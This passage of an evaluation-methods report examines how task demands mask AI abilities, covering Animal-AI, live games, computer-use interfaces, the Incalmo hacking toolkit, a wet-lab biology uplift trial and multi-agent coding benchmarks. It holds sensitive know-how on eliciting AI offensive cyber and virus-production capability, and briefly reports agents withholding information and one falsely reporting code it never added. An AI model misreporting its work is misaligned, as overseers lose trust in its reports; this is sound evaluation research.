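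Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (ICML 2026) why a smooth average can mislead. They found that successful attempts at any one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens on a logarithmic scale, so each task has its own fairly steep curve. The average rises steadily because different tasks become solvable at different token budgets.

Suppose the tokens a model needs for some task follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 20 million, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in base-10 logarithms. The model would succeed about 94% of the time with 50 million tokens, 11% with 10 million, and 0.003% with 2 million. Even from a thousand failures at 2 million tokens, evaluators would learn almost nothing about its chances at 50 million. Splitting a large budget into many short attempts would not help either.

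Short runs can still show that one model is better than another. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks with 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion tokens. But new models solved tasks that their predecessors could not, and these were hard to predict from older models or limited data. An evaluator could learn from the short runs that a model had improved without knowing which long attacks it could now complete.

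## Controls and movement: screens, simulated bodies and command lines

A model with enough memory and a large enough budget still has to turn its decisions into actions. Poor hand control held back the infants in Diamond and Lee's experiment. AI systems face similar *motor demands* when they have to click the right spot on a screen, steer a simulated body or type a command without a mistake, sometimes before the situation changes. If a test checks only the outcome, a model that makes the right decision but clicks slightly too far to the left scores zero.

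### Steering to hidden food

Animal-AI is a simulated laboratory in which AI agents take tests modelled on animal experiments. In most tests, the agent has to reach food. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) takes three principles from animal research. The subject must already have the basic functions the task assumes, such as moving and wanting food. Success must require the ability being tested. The experimenter must remove or control for anything else that could affect the result, such as a smell that leads a rat through a maze to the food.

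Beyret and colleagues kept the motor demands low by giving the agent a very simple body, a sphere that can move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, and push objects by bumping into them. An AI agent still starts out unable to steer round an obstacle, so the designers supplied an arena where agents can learn to move before they take the tests.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of object permanence. The software holds the agent still while a green ball of food drops behind a wall. An agent that understands the ball still exists should then go round the wall to get it.

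An agent could know where the food is and still fail. It might get stuck against the wall, turn too far and lose its bearings, never have learned that green balls are worth having, or move too slowly. Each attempt has a limit of t steps, and the agent loses 1/t of a point at every step. If the limit is 250 steps, the food is worth 1 point and the pass mark is 0.5, the agent has to reach the food within 125 steps. One that steers badly and takes 130 steps fails, just like one that never looks behind the wall. The opposite error is also possible, because an agent that searches every corner may find the food without remembering where it went.

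Animal-AI includes transparent walls, so an experimenter can set the same route with the food visible, much as Shinskey and colleagues did with netting curtains. An agent that fails both when the food is hidden and when it is visible probably has trouble with something other than hidden objects. Researchers have also applied Bayesian statistics to Animal-AI results to separate abilities from demands such as steering.

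*Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) reports that even the best agents in the first Animal-AI competition did significantly worse than a child on most kinds of test, including object permanence. The agents did better at fetching food, so they could steer across open ground, but they also fell short on tests of getting past obstacles. An agent that struggles with walls will struggle to reach food behind one, whether or not it understands that the food is still there.

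Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz gave the agent a body that is much harder to control, with four legs and eight joints. Each joint rotates in two directions, so the agent has to manage 16 angles to walk. They made the head light so it would not drag on the ground, and added an introductory level where the food lies straight ahead. In their version of the hidden-food test, the food moves behind a wall to one of two compartments, and the other contains a hole. An agent could fail this test by falling over on the way, even if it remembered the right compartment.

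Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz report no scores for trained agents, so their paper does not show how much the legs lower performance. They included the legs because they wanted to study how agents understand and coordinate their bodies. Walking is therefore part of the ability they target, but it would be a task demand in a test of object permanence.

### Games that wait for the player

Video games require players to act in time as well as accurately. Language models often take several seconds to respond, and by then the enemy or the ball has moved. *VideoGameBench* (2025), a set of tests based on popular games, has a "Lite" version that pauses the game while the model thinks, to separate reasoning from reaction time.

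*Orak* (2025) compared paused and live play in the strategy game StarCraft. At the easy level, all three models tested had perfect scores when the game paused, but only GPT-4o kept its perfect score in live play. At the hard level, all three scored zero in live play. Speed alone does not explain these results, because GPT-4o averaged 27 seconds per step, slower than GPT-4o mini at 20 but faster than Gemini 2.5 Pro at 99.

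A larger experiment used current models. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, had AI agents build 100 small games, such as one where the player enters a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. Each game has a counterpart that poses the same problem but does not require quick reactions. These are the pass rates at the highest difficulty:

| Model | Live game | Counterpart without time pressure |
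|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 1% |

All five models seem poor at these games from their live scores, and only their scores on the counterparts show how much they differ. The demand to respond in real time hid the most ability in the stronger models, as token budgets did on long hacking tasks. The two Qwen models failed even when they had time, so slow responses cannot be their main problem.

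Aggarwal and Welleck also slowed down the original games. Astra's pass rate was 9% at normal speed, 17% at quarter speed, 48% at one-sixteenth speed, 57% at one sixty-fourth speed, and 75% when the game paused for each move. Letting Astra reason for longer raised its pass rate from 58% to 75% in paused games, but only from 8% to 9% in live ones, because the extra reasoning took up time.

The researchers tested Luna at all five levels of difficulty. Pausing the live games helped it most, raising its pass rate from 6% to 30%, and simpler controls added about three more points. In live play, explaining the rules raised its score from 11% to 16% on games with unfamiliar controls.

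The paused score may overstate the ability that the live games test, because a pause also stops the objects on the screen and the model no longer has to predict where they will be when it acts. The only person who tried a sample of the live games, a member of the research team, solved 9 out of 20, which suggests that time pressure makes them hard for people too. Whether to remove the time pressure depends on the threat model, since an attacker at a command line can usually stop to think but a system flying a drone cannot.

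Some models can reduce the time pressure themselves by writing and running code. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra do this, its score on the live games rose from 9% to 31%. On the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found the keys and clicked them within a fifth of a second. A ban on code, like the one in Apple's puzzle study, would have hidden this ability.

Scores on live tasks also depend on the hardware that runs the model, so faster chips could raise a score without any change in the model. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) avoids this by advancing the game according to how many tokens the model writes, so longer reasoning still uses more game time, regardless of hardware speed.

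*GameWorld* (2026) instead removes the demand for fine control. A general-purpose model may choose a sensible move but be unable to give the exact screen position or time a key press correctly. The software therefore translates each type of move into a fixed key press or click. It accepts only one command per reply and rejects commands that bundle several decisions, so the model still has to do the planning.

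### Screens and text commands

*Computer-use agents* operate ordinary software by looking at screenshots and sending mouse and keyboard actions. To click a button, the model writes out the button's coordinates. On a long task, even a low error rate per click can make most attempts fail.

In *Programming with Pixels* (2025), a test of software engineering, the best agent averaged 10.2% with only a mouse and keyboard. The best average rose to 46.8% when agents had commands for editing files and controlling the computer directly. An evaluator who saw only the first score could have concluded that these models were poor programmers.

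That gap has since narrowed. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) compared screen controls with text commands on four kinds of task, using the same model, instructions and underlying operations. The tasks are scored differently, but all scores run from 0 to 100.

| Task | Text commands | Screen controls |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a place from a description | 83.9 | 85.2 |
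| Finding a place with a guide's help | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Marking part of an object in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Marking described objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The largest difference was four points, and the agent scored higher with the screen on two of the four tasks. However, these screens were more convenient than much commercial software, because the researchers had designed them for the agent and other programs behind them did some of the precise work, such as tracing an object's outline after a click.

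Commands can even be the harder interface. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, gave agents 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, such as editing slides or renaming audio tracks. Some agents used the screen. Others had to use a prepared set of commands for each program and could not write their own code to change the files. Three models worked in both ways:

| Model | Screen | Prepared commands |
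|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate with commands, at 48.2%. Zhou and colleagues sampled 80 of its failures and attributed 94% of them to commands that were missing or did not work as described. Repairing the command set raised the success rate to 69.3%, so much of the original shortfall came from the tools. The 69.3% is an upper bound on what better commands could achieve, because the researchers used the marking program to find out what was missing.

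Other comparisons show how much the choice of tasks matters. In *OpenComputer* (2026), screen agents passed more of 343 shared tasks than a command-line agent, but the command-line agent took about half as long per task (141 seconds, compared with 288 for the faster screen agent). In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), command-line agents led by 27% to 47% on 45 phone tasks, but the researchers had chosen tasks that favour commands. The agents also ran on different models, so the interface may not account for the whole lead.

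Evaluators therefore cannot assume that replacing clicks with commands makes a test easier. It is safer to try both, and to let the agent write its own code where an attacker could.

### The Incalmo toolkit

In a study released in June 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic found a much larger effect in hacking. They asked six models to attack ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. Using ordinary commands, no model completed an attack on any network, and only one managed to extract a single file. The researchers then gave the models a toolkit called Incalmo, which translates high-level instructions into detailed commands and runs them. Anthropic reported that models using Incalmo fully succeeded on five networks and partly on four.

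In a later version of the study, *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 made five attempts on each of 40 networks. An attempt counted as a success if the model reached at least one of the network's targets.

| Result | Ordinary commands | With Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five attempts | 3 networks | 37 networks |
| Success in all five attempts | 0 networks | 28 networks |
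| Every target reached across the five attempts | 0 networks | 9 networks |

The evidence only partly supports the idea that the models already knew how to attack a network and failed only because they couldn't carry out the steps. Between 6% and 41% of the unaided models' relevant actions used incorrect commands, and one such error can block everything that depends on it.

But the unaided models also planned badly. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of their commands had nothing to do with the attack. The output of every command stayed in their context window, so low-level detail may have distracted them. If so, the toolkit helped partly by reducing the demand on memory. But we would also expect irrelevant commands from a model that could not work out the next step.

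Singer and colleagues also tested the models without the high-level instructions. The models could choose from 19 ready-made smaller actions, similar to those the toolkit uses, and could still look up what they had learned about the network. None of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. This suggests that the models had trouble combining small actions into a working attack as well as writing commands correctly. The trouble with combining actions seems to reflect a lack of the ability being tested more than a problem with the controls.

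GameWorld translated moves into key presses, but the toolkit did much more. One instruction could set off a series of actions, and the toolkit both supplied technical knowledge and carried out the actions. It also kept organised records and could suggest next steps on request. Without these records and suggestions, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks out of ten.

The choice of model made less difference than the toolkit. Small models with Incalmo succeeded on nine of the ten networks, while larger models without it succeeded on two. All ten models that used the toolkit succeeded on between six and nine networks. Either every model could do the remaining planning, or the toolkit left little for them to plan. Researchers could test this by having a simple program with fixed rules choose the instructions. If that program did nearly as well, the toolkit would account for most of the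 success.

Singer and colleagues tried the reverse on three networks by having Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out the high-level instructions in place of the toolkit's own programs. The model failed on every network when it did all five kinds of work, but it could succeed when it took over only one, depending on which. They limited the model to ten exchanges per instruction, so a higher limit might have improved these results.

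The assisted scores also may not predict success in real attacks. Anthropic says the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that threatening real networks would require new tools. The simulated networks had no active defences, and the attacks relied on known weaknesses.

The original low scores accurately reflected what the models could do with ordinary commands and the prompts the researchers tried. They were false negatives only if read as a measure of what the same models could do with a specialised toolkit, which they badly underestimated. At first, an attacker would have needed the expertise to build such a toolkit, and Incalmo has about 8,000 lines of code. The researchers then released it publicly, which made the assisted test more relevant even though the models had not changed.

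According to Schneier on Security's *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks using only standard tools. It succeeded in two of five attempts on a network modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Without the toolkit, it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks in the new test.

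Anthropic compared these attempts with those of the older Sonnet 3.5. Without the toolkit, Sonnet 3.5 had misjudged its situation and given up before it found the computers it was supposed to attack. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 3.5 could reason strategically when the toolkit handled the details, but that it lacked technical knowledge and could not solve problems on its own.

Sonnet 4.5 had knowledge and skills that Sonnet 3.5 lacked, so its success does not show that the older model already had the full ability. But the assisted scores did give some warning, because they showed in June 2025 that models could direct an attack if something else supplied the missing skills. Within seven months, a model had enough of those skills itself to succeed on some networks, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was completing the 32-step attack in The Last Ones. Evaluators who had tested the 2025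 models only with ordinary commands would have seen almost nothing but failures before these successes.

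## Hands-on skill in biology trials

The Incalmo toolkit carried out hacking commands for a model that chose what to do, but in a biology laboratory a person has to carry out the physical steps. A model can explain how to keep cells alive, but someone must handle the liquids without contaminating them and notice when the cells look unhealthy. Much of this skill is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people usually gain from practice or from watching someone else. When a novice with a model fails, the model may have given bad advice, or the novice may have asked the wrong question or carried out good advice badly.

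Whether a model has the knowledge is therefore a separate question from whether a novice succeeds with its help. Researchers can study the first by testing the model alone. The second requires a trial that measures *uplift*, which is how much more people achieve with access to a model than a comparison group achieves without one.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the largest uplift trial yet in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to also use the latest models from Anthropic,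 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters.

Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks, with unlimited attempts. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

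| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers preregistered. Five people completed all three core tasks with the internet alone, and four did so with models. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though cell culture came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% without (p = 0.025). The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, so this result is only suggestive.

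### Low completion rates and statistical power

With nine completions in total, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. A study's *power* is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

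n = 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The expected rates give about 72 people per group, close to the team's figure of 75. But with the actual rate of 6.6% in the internet group, detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take about 350 people per group. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

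The trial is much stronger evidence against a very large effect. If models had raised the completion rate to the 40% the team planned for, about 31 people in the group with model access would have finished, but only four did.

Most forecasters had also expected more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted 8% and 16%.

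The main outcome also depended on a few unusually successful people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. If success at cloning and virus production had been independent, only about two people in each group would have completed all three core tasks. Instead, five people did in one group and four in the other, which suggests that the same people tended to succeed at everything. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

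To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. It estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, a range from a modest loss to more than a doubling. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The team added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than a registered outcome.

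### Progress step by step

Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got, much as AISI counts completed steps in The Last Ones. The group with models was ahead at every step except the final step of molecular cloning.

This is weaker evidence than 21 independent wins would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four. A group that starts more tasks can therefore stay ahead at later steps even if AI gives it no further help. A statistical model based on the furthest step each person reached gave an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

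Some of the model group's lead probably came from a quicker start. In the cloning task, participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group. In cell culture, the model group kept its lead and succeeded about six days earlier on average.

Counting the steps participants complete makes a trial more sensitive, but early steps, such as choosing the right materials, are further from the harm of making a virus. Early progress matters more if people would have finished with extra time, but the trial stopped everyone after eight weeks, so we don't know whether they would have.

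### Novices on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models of the same period gave a much larger benefit on computer-based tasks. The study tested novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

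Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, about three and a half times as high. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory experiments, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for experts without models. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores. Models gave no benefit on a virus design task for which every participant received the key scientific paper. Models may help less when someone already has the right source.

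The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%, so the novices were missing much of what the models could offer before any laboratory work began. The novices were also overconfident, and were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident.

The written results depend on just ten people, which is a weakness. Some participants also found questions online from two of the public tests, though the researchers asked them not to look at the answers and stopped using one of the tests early.

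### Where the cloning attempts failed

A later analysis of the Active Site records points to a cause other than laboratory skill, which the contrast between the two studies suggests is the obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, analysed the participants' chats and notebooks. The analysis focused on a part of the cloning task that people could do entirely at a computer, choosing which pieces of DNA to join and how.

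Many participants requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis counted what people requested. By that count, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so most failures seemed to come from the work at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues instead counted what each person used in their last attempt.

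| Stage of the cloning task | People remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the model group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

Of the people who chose correctly, 12 of 56 (21%) then succeeded in the laboratory on the original count, compared with 12 of 29 (41%) on the new count. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the model group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

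The models contributed to the wrong choices. Hong and colleagues found that the models often generated incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. A better prompt might therefore have produced the right answer in some cases, so the novices' chat logs cannot fully separate missing knowledge from poor elicitation.

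### What the trial's result can mean

The result may be a true negative, at least for large effects of mid-2025 models on the performance of unaided novices. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory, and those given models had leading ones without safety filters. Those who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. By the end, people with models found them less useful than they had in week two, while people without them had become more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

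The first reasons to suspect a false negative are the trial's low power and the model group's lead at almost every step. Poor use of the models may also have contributed. A photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. However, the number of images people uploaded did not predict success at cell culture. That comparison is hard to interpret, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

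If novices did not know what to ask, the trial understates the models' knowledge, but not necessarily the danger from novices, because an attacker with no training would have the same difficulty. Luca Righetti, another senior author, argues in a post for METR (2026) that such trials measure the combination of a model's ability and people's skill in using it. Either could improve after a trial ends, as people gain experience and other companies build tools around the model.

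The computer-based tests may instead be the misleading ones. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write many of the tests' questions in technical language. An expert who asks such a question can often spot a bad answer, but a novice whose cells are dying first has to work out what to describe. Tests that only require the model or the novice to pick out correct statements remove even more of this work.

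The cloning records fit a mixture of these explanations, with both the models' advice and the participants' laboratory work limiting the result. Many attempts failed at a computer-based step, so poor laboratory skill cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies. But more than half of the people who got that step right still failed afterwards.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning and did not require participants to combine the stages into one project. But participants were not allowed to study outside the sessions or ask other people for help, as a real attacker could.

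### Newer models and laboratory robots

Evidence from later in 2026 comes mostly from computer-based tests and robots, with much less from novices at the bench. Hindustan Times reported in May that the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held back the cloning attempts, and expect that future trials could find more uplift.

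Robots could remove some of the need for manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, found that models could write valid instructions for a liquid-handling robot, with the appropriate steps for joining DNA. Its developers then had OpenAI's o4-mini guide a real robot in a laboratory experiment. A person gave the model the manufacturer's instructions, photographs of the equipment and the locations of the materials, and the model had to calculate the volumes itself. This tested much less than the Active Site trial, because a person had already chosen the procedure and prepared the equipment. The model also dates from 2025.

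Experienced users may gain more from AI than novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. The Active Site trial found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit in cell culture, but it had excluded anyone with much experience. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early work in which AI directs the design of experiments and people carry them out. A trial of novices provides little evidence about the risk from skilled people working this way.

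The internet group's results do not depend on the models, so they should stay relevant longer than the trial's findings about AI. They are a baseline for what novices can do without AI, and they give mixed support to the idea that inexperience protects against misuse. Few of the group managed cloning or virus production, but more than half succeeded at cell culture, which many had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills.

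The upper limit of 2.62 on the benefit applies only to mid-2025 models as novices then used them. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. After seeing the results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey still expected only 7% of a group using models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. That forecast could be too low if better advice on cloning prevents as many failures as the records suggest it would.

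A repeat trial of the same size would have a good chance of detecting a gain of 15 percentage points, Righetti's example of a result that would clarify the risk. It would probably miss a rise from 6.6% to 12%. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti proposes new trials about every six months to check whether quicker tests are still reliable. If a trial found more uplift than expected, a developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

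## Coordination between agents

In the Active Site trial, the novice could see the cells and the model had the technical knowledge, so success depended on each getting the right information from the other. A test that gives one job to several AI agents creates the same difficulty. Each agent has its own context window and gets information about the others' work only through messages or shared files. A team can therefore fail even if each agent could have done its own part, or the whole job, alone.

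### Agents that each see half

In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Davidson, Fourney and colleagues used mazes to measure how much performance models lose when they have to coordinate. They tested 32 models in three conditions. In the first, one agent saw the whole maze. In the second, one agent saw two copies of the maze, each with about half the squares hidden, that together showed the whole maze. In the third, two instances of the same model each received one of the incomplete copies and had to agree on every move by message.

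The second condition divides the information without requiring cooperation. About a third of the models did significantly worse in this condition than with the whole maze, but nearly all did worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves. One pair of Grok 3 agents failed because the first gave positions as row and column, while the second read them as column and row. The mistake was not obvious because the start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order.

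Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the method to 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent can solve alone. They define the loss as:

collaboration tax = score of one agent with all the information − score of two copies with part of it each

The weakest of the 11 models tested lost roughly half of their solo score, and stronger models lost less. This fits Hu and Frank's finding that an added task demand lowers weaker models' performance the most. Scores also depended on the partner. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.93 out of 1, but GPT-5 paired with the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.71 to 0.76, depending on which model went first.

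Agents in failed pairs often stated facts that neither had been given, or did not ask for information they lacked. They also tended to answer without combining the information both had, or to accept a partner's answer without working it out themselves. When Sun and colleagues added instructions against all four behaviors, pairs recovered about 38% of the loss (95% interval 24% to 52%), so part of the loss came from the original prompt.

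More capable models do not always cooperate better. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) simulated a group of agents that lost nothing by helping each other and were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication to distinguish agents that could not do the work from agents that did not cooperate. Several capable models withheld information that they had no reason to keep. A low team score caused by such withholding resembles a refusal more than a lack of skill.

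### CooperBench

Programming offers a more realistic test, because developers often have to change the same code at the same time. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task involves adding two new features to the same program. The features are compatible, but adding them usually means editing overlapping code.

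In the solo condition, one agent writes both features. In the paired condition, each agent writes one, working in its own copy of the program with a description of only its own feature. The agents can message each other at any time but cannot see each other's code. A small AI model first resolves trivial clashes between their changes, such as different indentation, so that these do not count as failures to coordinate. Software then merges the changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair passes only if both features work.

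The latest version of the study, from October 2026, reports that pairs succeeded at least 30% less often on average than one agent doing both jobs. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Even on tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone, the best models failed as pairs about half the time. Under the same constraints, agents solved three out of ten tasks and pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten, so the tasks were still feasible when the work was divided.

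Some of those failures may come from ordinary unreliability, since an agent that wrote a feature correctly once may fail the next time. If each agent repeated its success 90% of the time, both would succeed in 81% of attempts, and the other 19% would fail even with no coordination problem. That would still leave most of the failures unexplained.

Earlier versions of the study give different headline figures. A workshop version of *CooperBench* has 600 tasks and reports an average drop of 30% across all levels of difficulty. The January 2026 version also reports 30%, but emphasises that pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded only 25% of the time, about half their solo rate. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), one of the researchers cited the larger loss, saying that the best agents lose "nearly half their capability" in pairs. The figures are compatible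 because the average includes weaker models, whose low solo scores could not fall as far.

The latest version describes three kinds of failure:

- Agents send vague, late or inaccurate messages.
- Agents break their commitments or have wrong expectations about what their partner is doing.
- Agents have trouble using version control, the software that tracks and combines changes to code, while both are working.

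The January version did not list version control, and it treated broken commitments and wrong expectations as separate kinds of failure. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand for that version and attributed 42% to wrong expectations, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program did not contain the check. Its partner could not see the code, so it had no way to verify the report.

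Agents spent up to 20% of their actions on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents could agree on which lines each would change and still write incompatible code. One pair, for example, divided up the lines successfully but never discussed what values their code should use. The number of actions spent on messages was probably not the main problem, since raising the limit of 100 actions per agent did not improve results.

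On 46 tasks, the success rate fell as agents were added, from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent also brought another feature to write, a constant success rate per feature would give about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The extra work alone would therefore not explain the full decline.

### Lack of skill or lack of structure

A pair of agents may fail because the models are bad at coordinating or because nobody has organised their work. In May 2026, the CooperBench project reran its tasks with GPT-5.5 and added a structured team, with one agent as lead and the other as a member. The agents shared a task list and a folder for notes, a form of external memory, and the lead combined both agents' changes at the end. The online report names no authors, but it links to the full records on the project's own data account, and the project's public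 code offers the report's three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents with shared version control | 329 of 645 | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 362 of 652 | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Lead and member with a shared task list | 390 of 636 | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

Chance could explain the gap between the plain pairs and the single agent (p is about 0.10 if the tasks are independent), but it is very unlikely to explain the ten-point gap between the plain pairs and the structured teams (p is about 0.0002). Both used the same model, so the difference comes from how the work was organised. The plain pairs also did much better than the GPT-5 pairs in January, which reached 25%, but the rerun changed both the model and the tools, so the newer model may not explain all of the improvement.

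On a smaller set of 50 tasks, the full team passed 31. Without the task list, it passed 20 of the 48 tasks that produced a result, and without the shared folder, 15 of 46. Without the rules for reporting progress, it passed 35 of 50. Under those rules, the lead had spent time repeatedly asking the other agent to mark items as done.

In 72% of the plain pairs' failures, no tests ran, usually because the changes could not be applied or the combined program would not load. When two sets of changes conflicted, the marking software used only the first agent's code, which lacked the second feature. In 32% of all plain pairs, the agents had copied each other's changes until both had identical code, which could leave out one of the features. A zero for such a pair is almost no evidence of how well either agent can program.

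Structure may help by improving coordination or by reducing the need for it. *CooperAgents* (June 2026), a follow-up to CooperBench, points to the second explanation. It counted cases where a single agent got a feature working but a team broke it. It found none among 28 pairs of features when agents worked in turn, each starting from the previous agent's finished code, and seven when agents worked at the same time and merged their changes afterwards. These are small samples from single runs.

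When agents worked in turn, the second could still damage the first one's feature. The project therefore had each agent leave a short test of its feature, which later agents' changes had to pass. On 14 tasks where such damage was common, the team passed 8 instead of 5. On two other sets of tasks, where there was little or no such damage to prevent, the team passed one task fewer.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, found that clear descriptions of the work also matter. Two agents that could not communicate wrote different parts of the same code. With a full description, their combined code passed 58% of tests, compared with 89% for one agent. With only the names and inputs of each part, the pair's score fell to 25% and the single agent's to 56%. Chacón Sartori attributes 16 points of the pair's loss relative to one agent to coordination and 11 to information the pair could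 not see.

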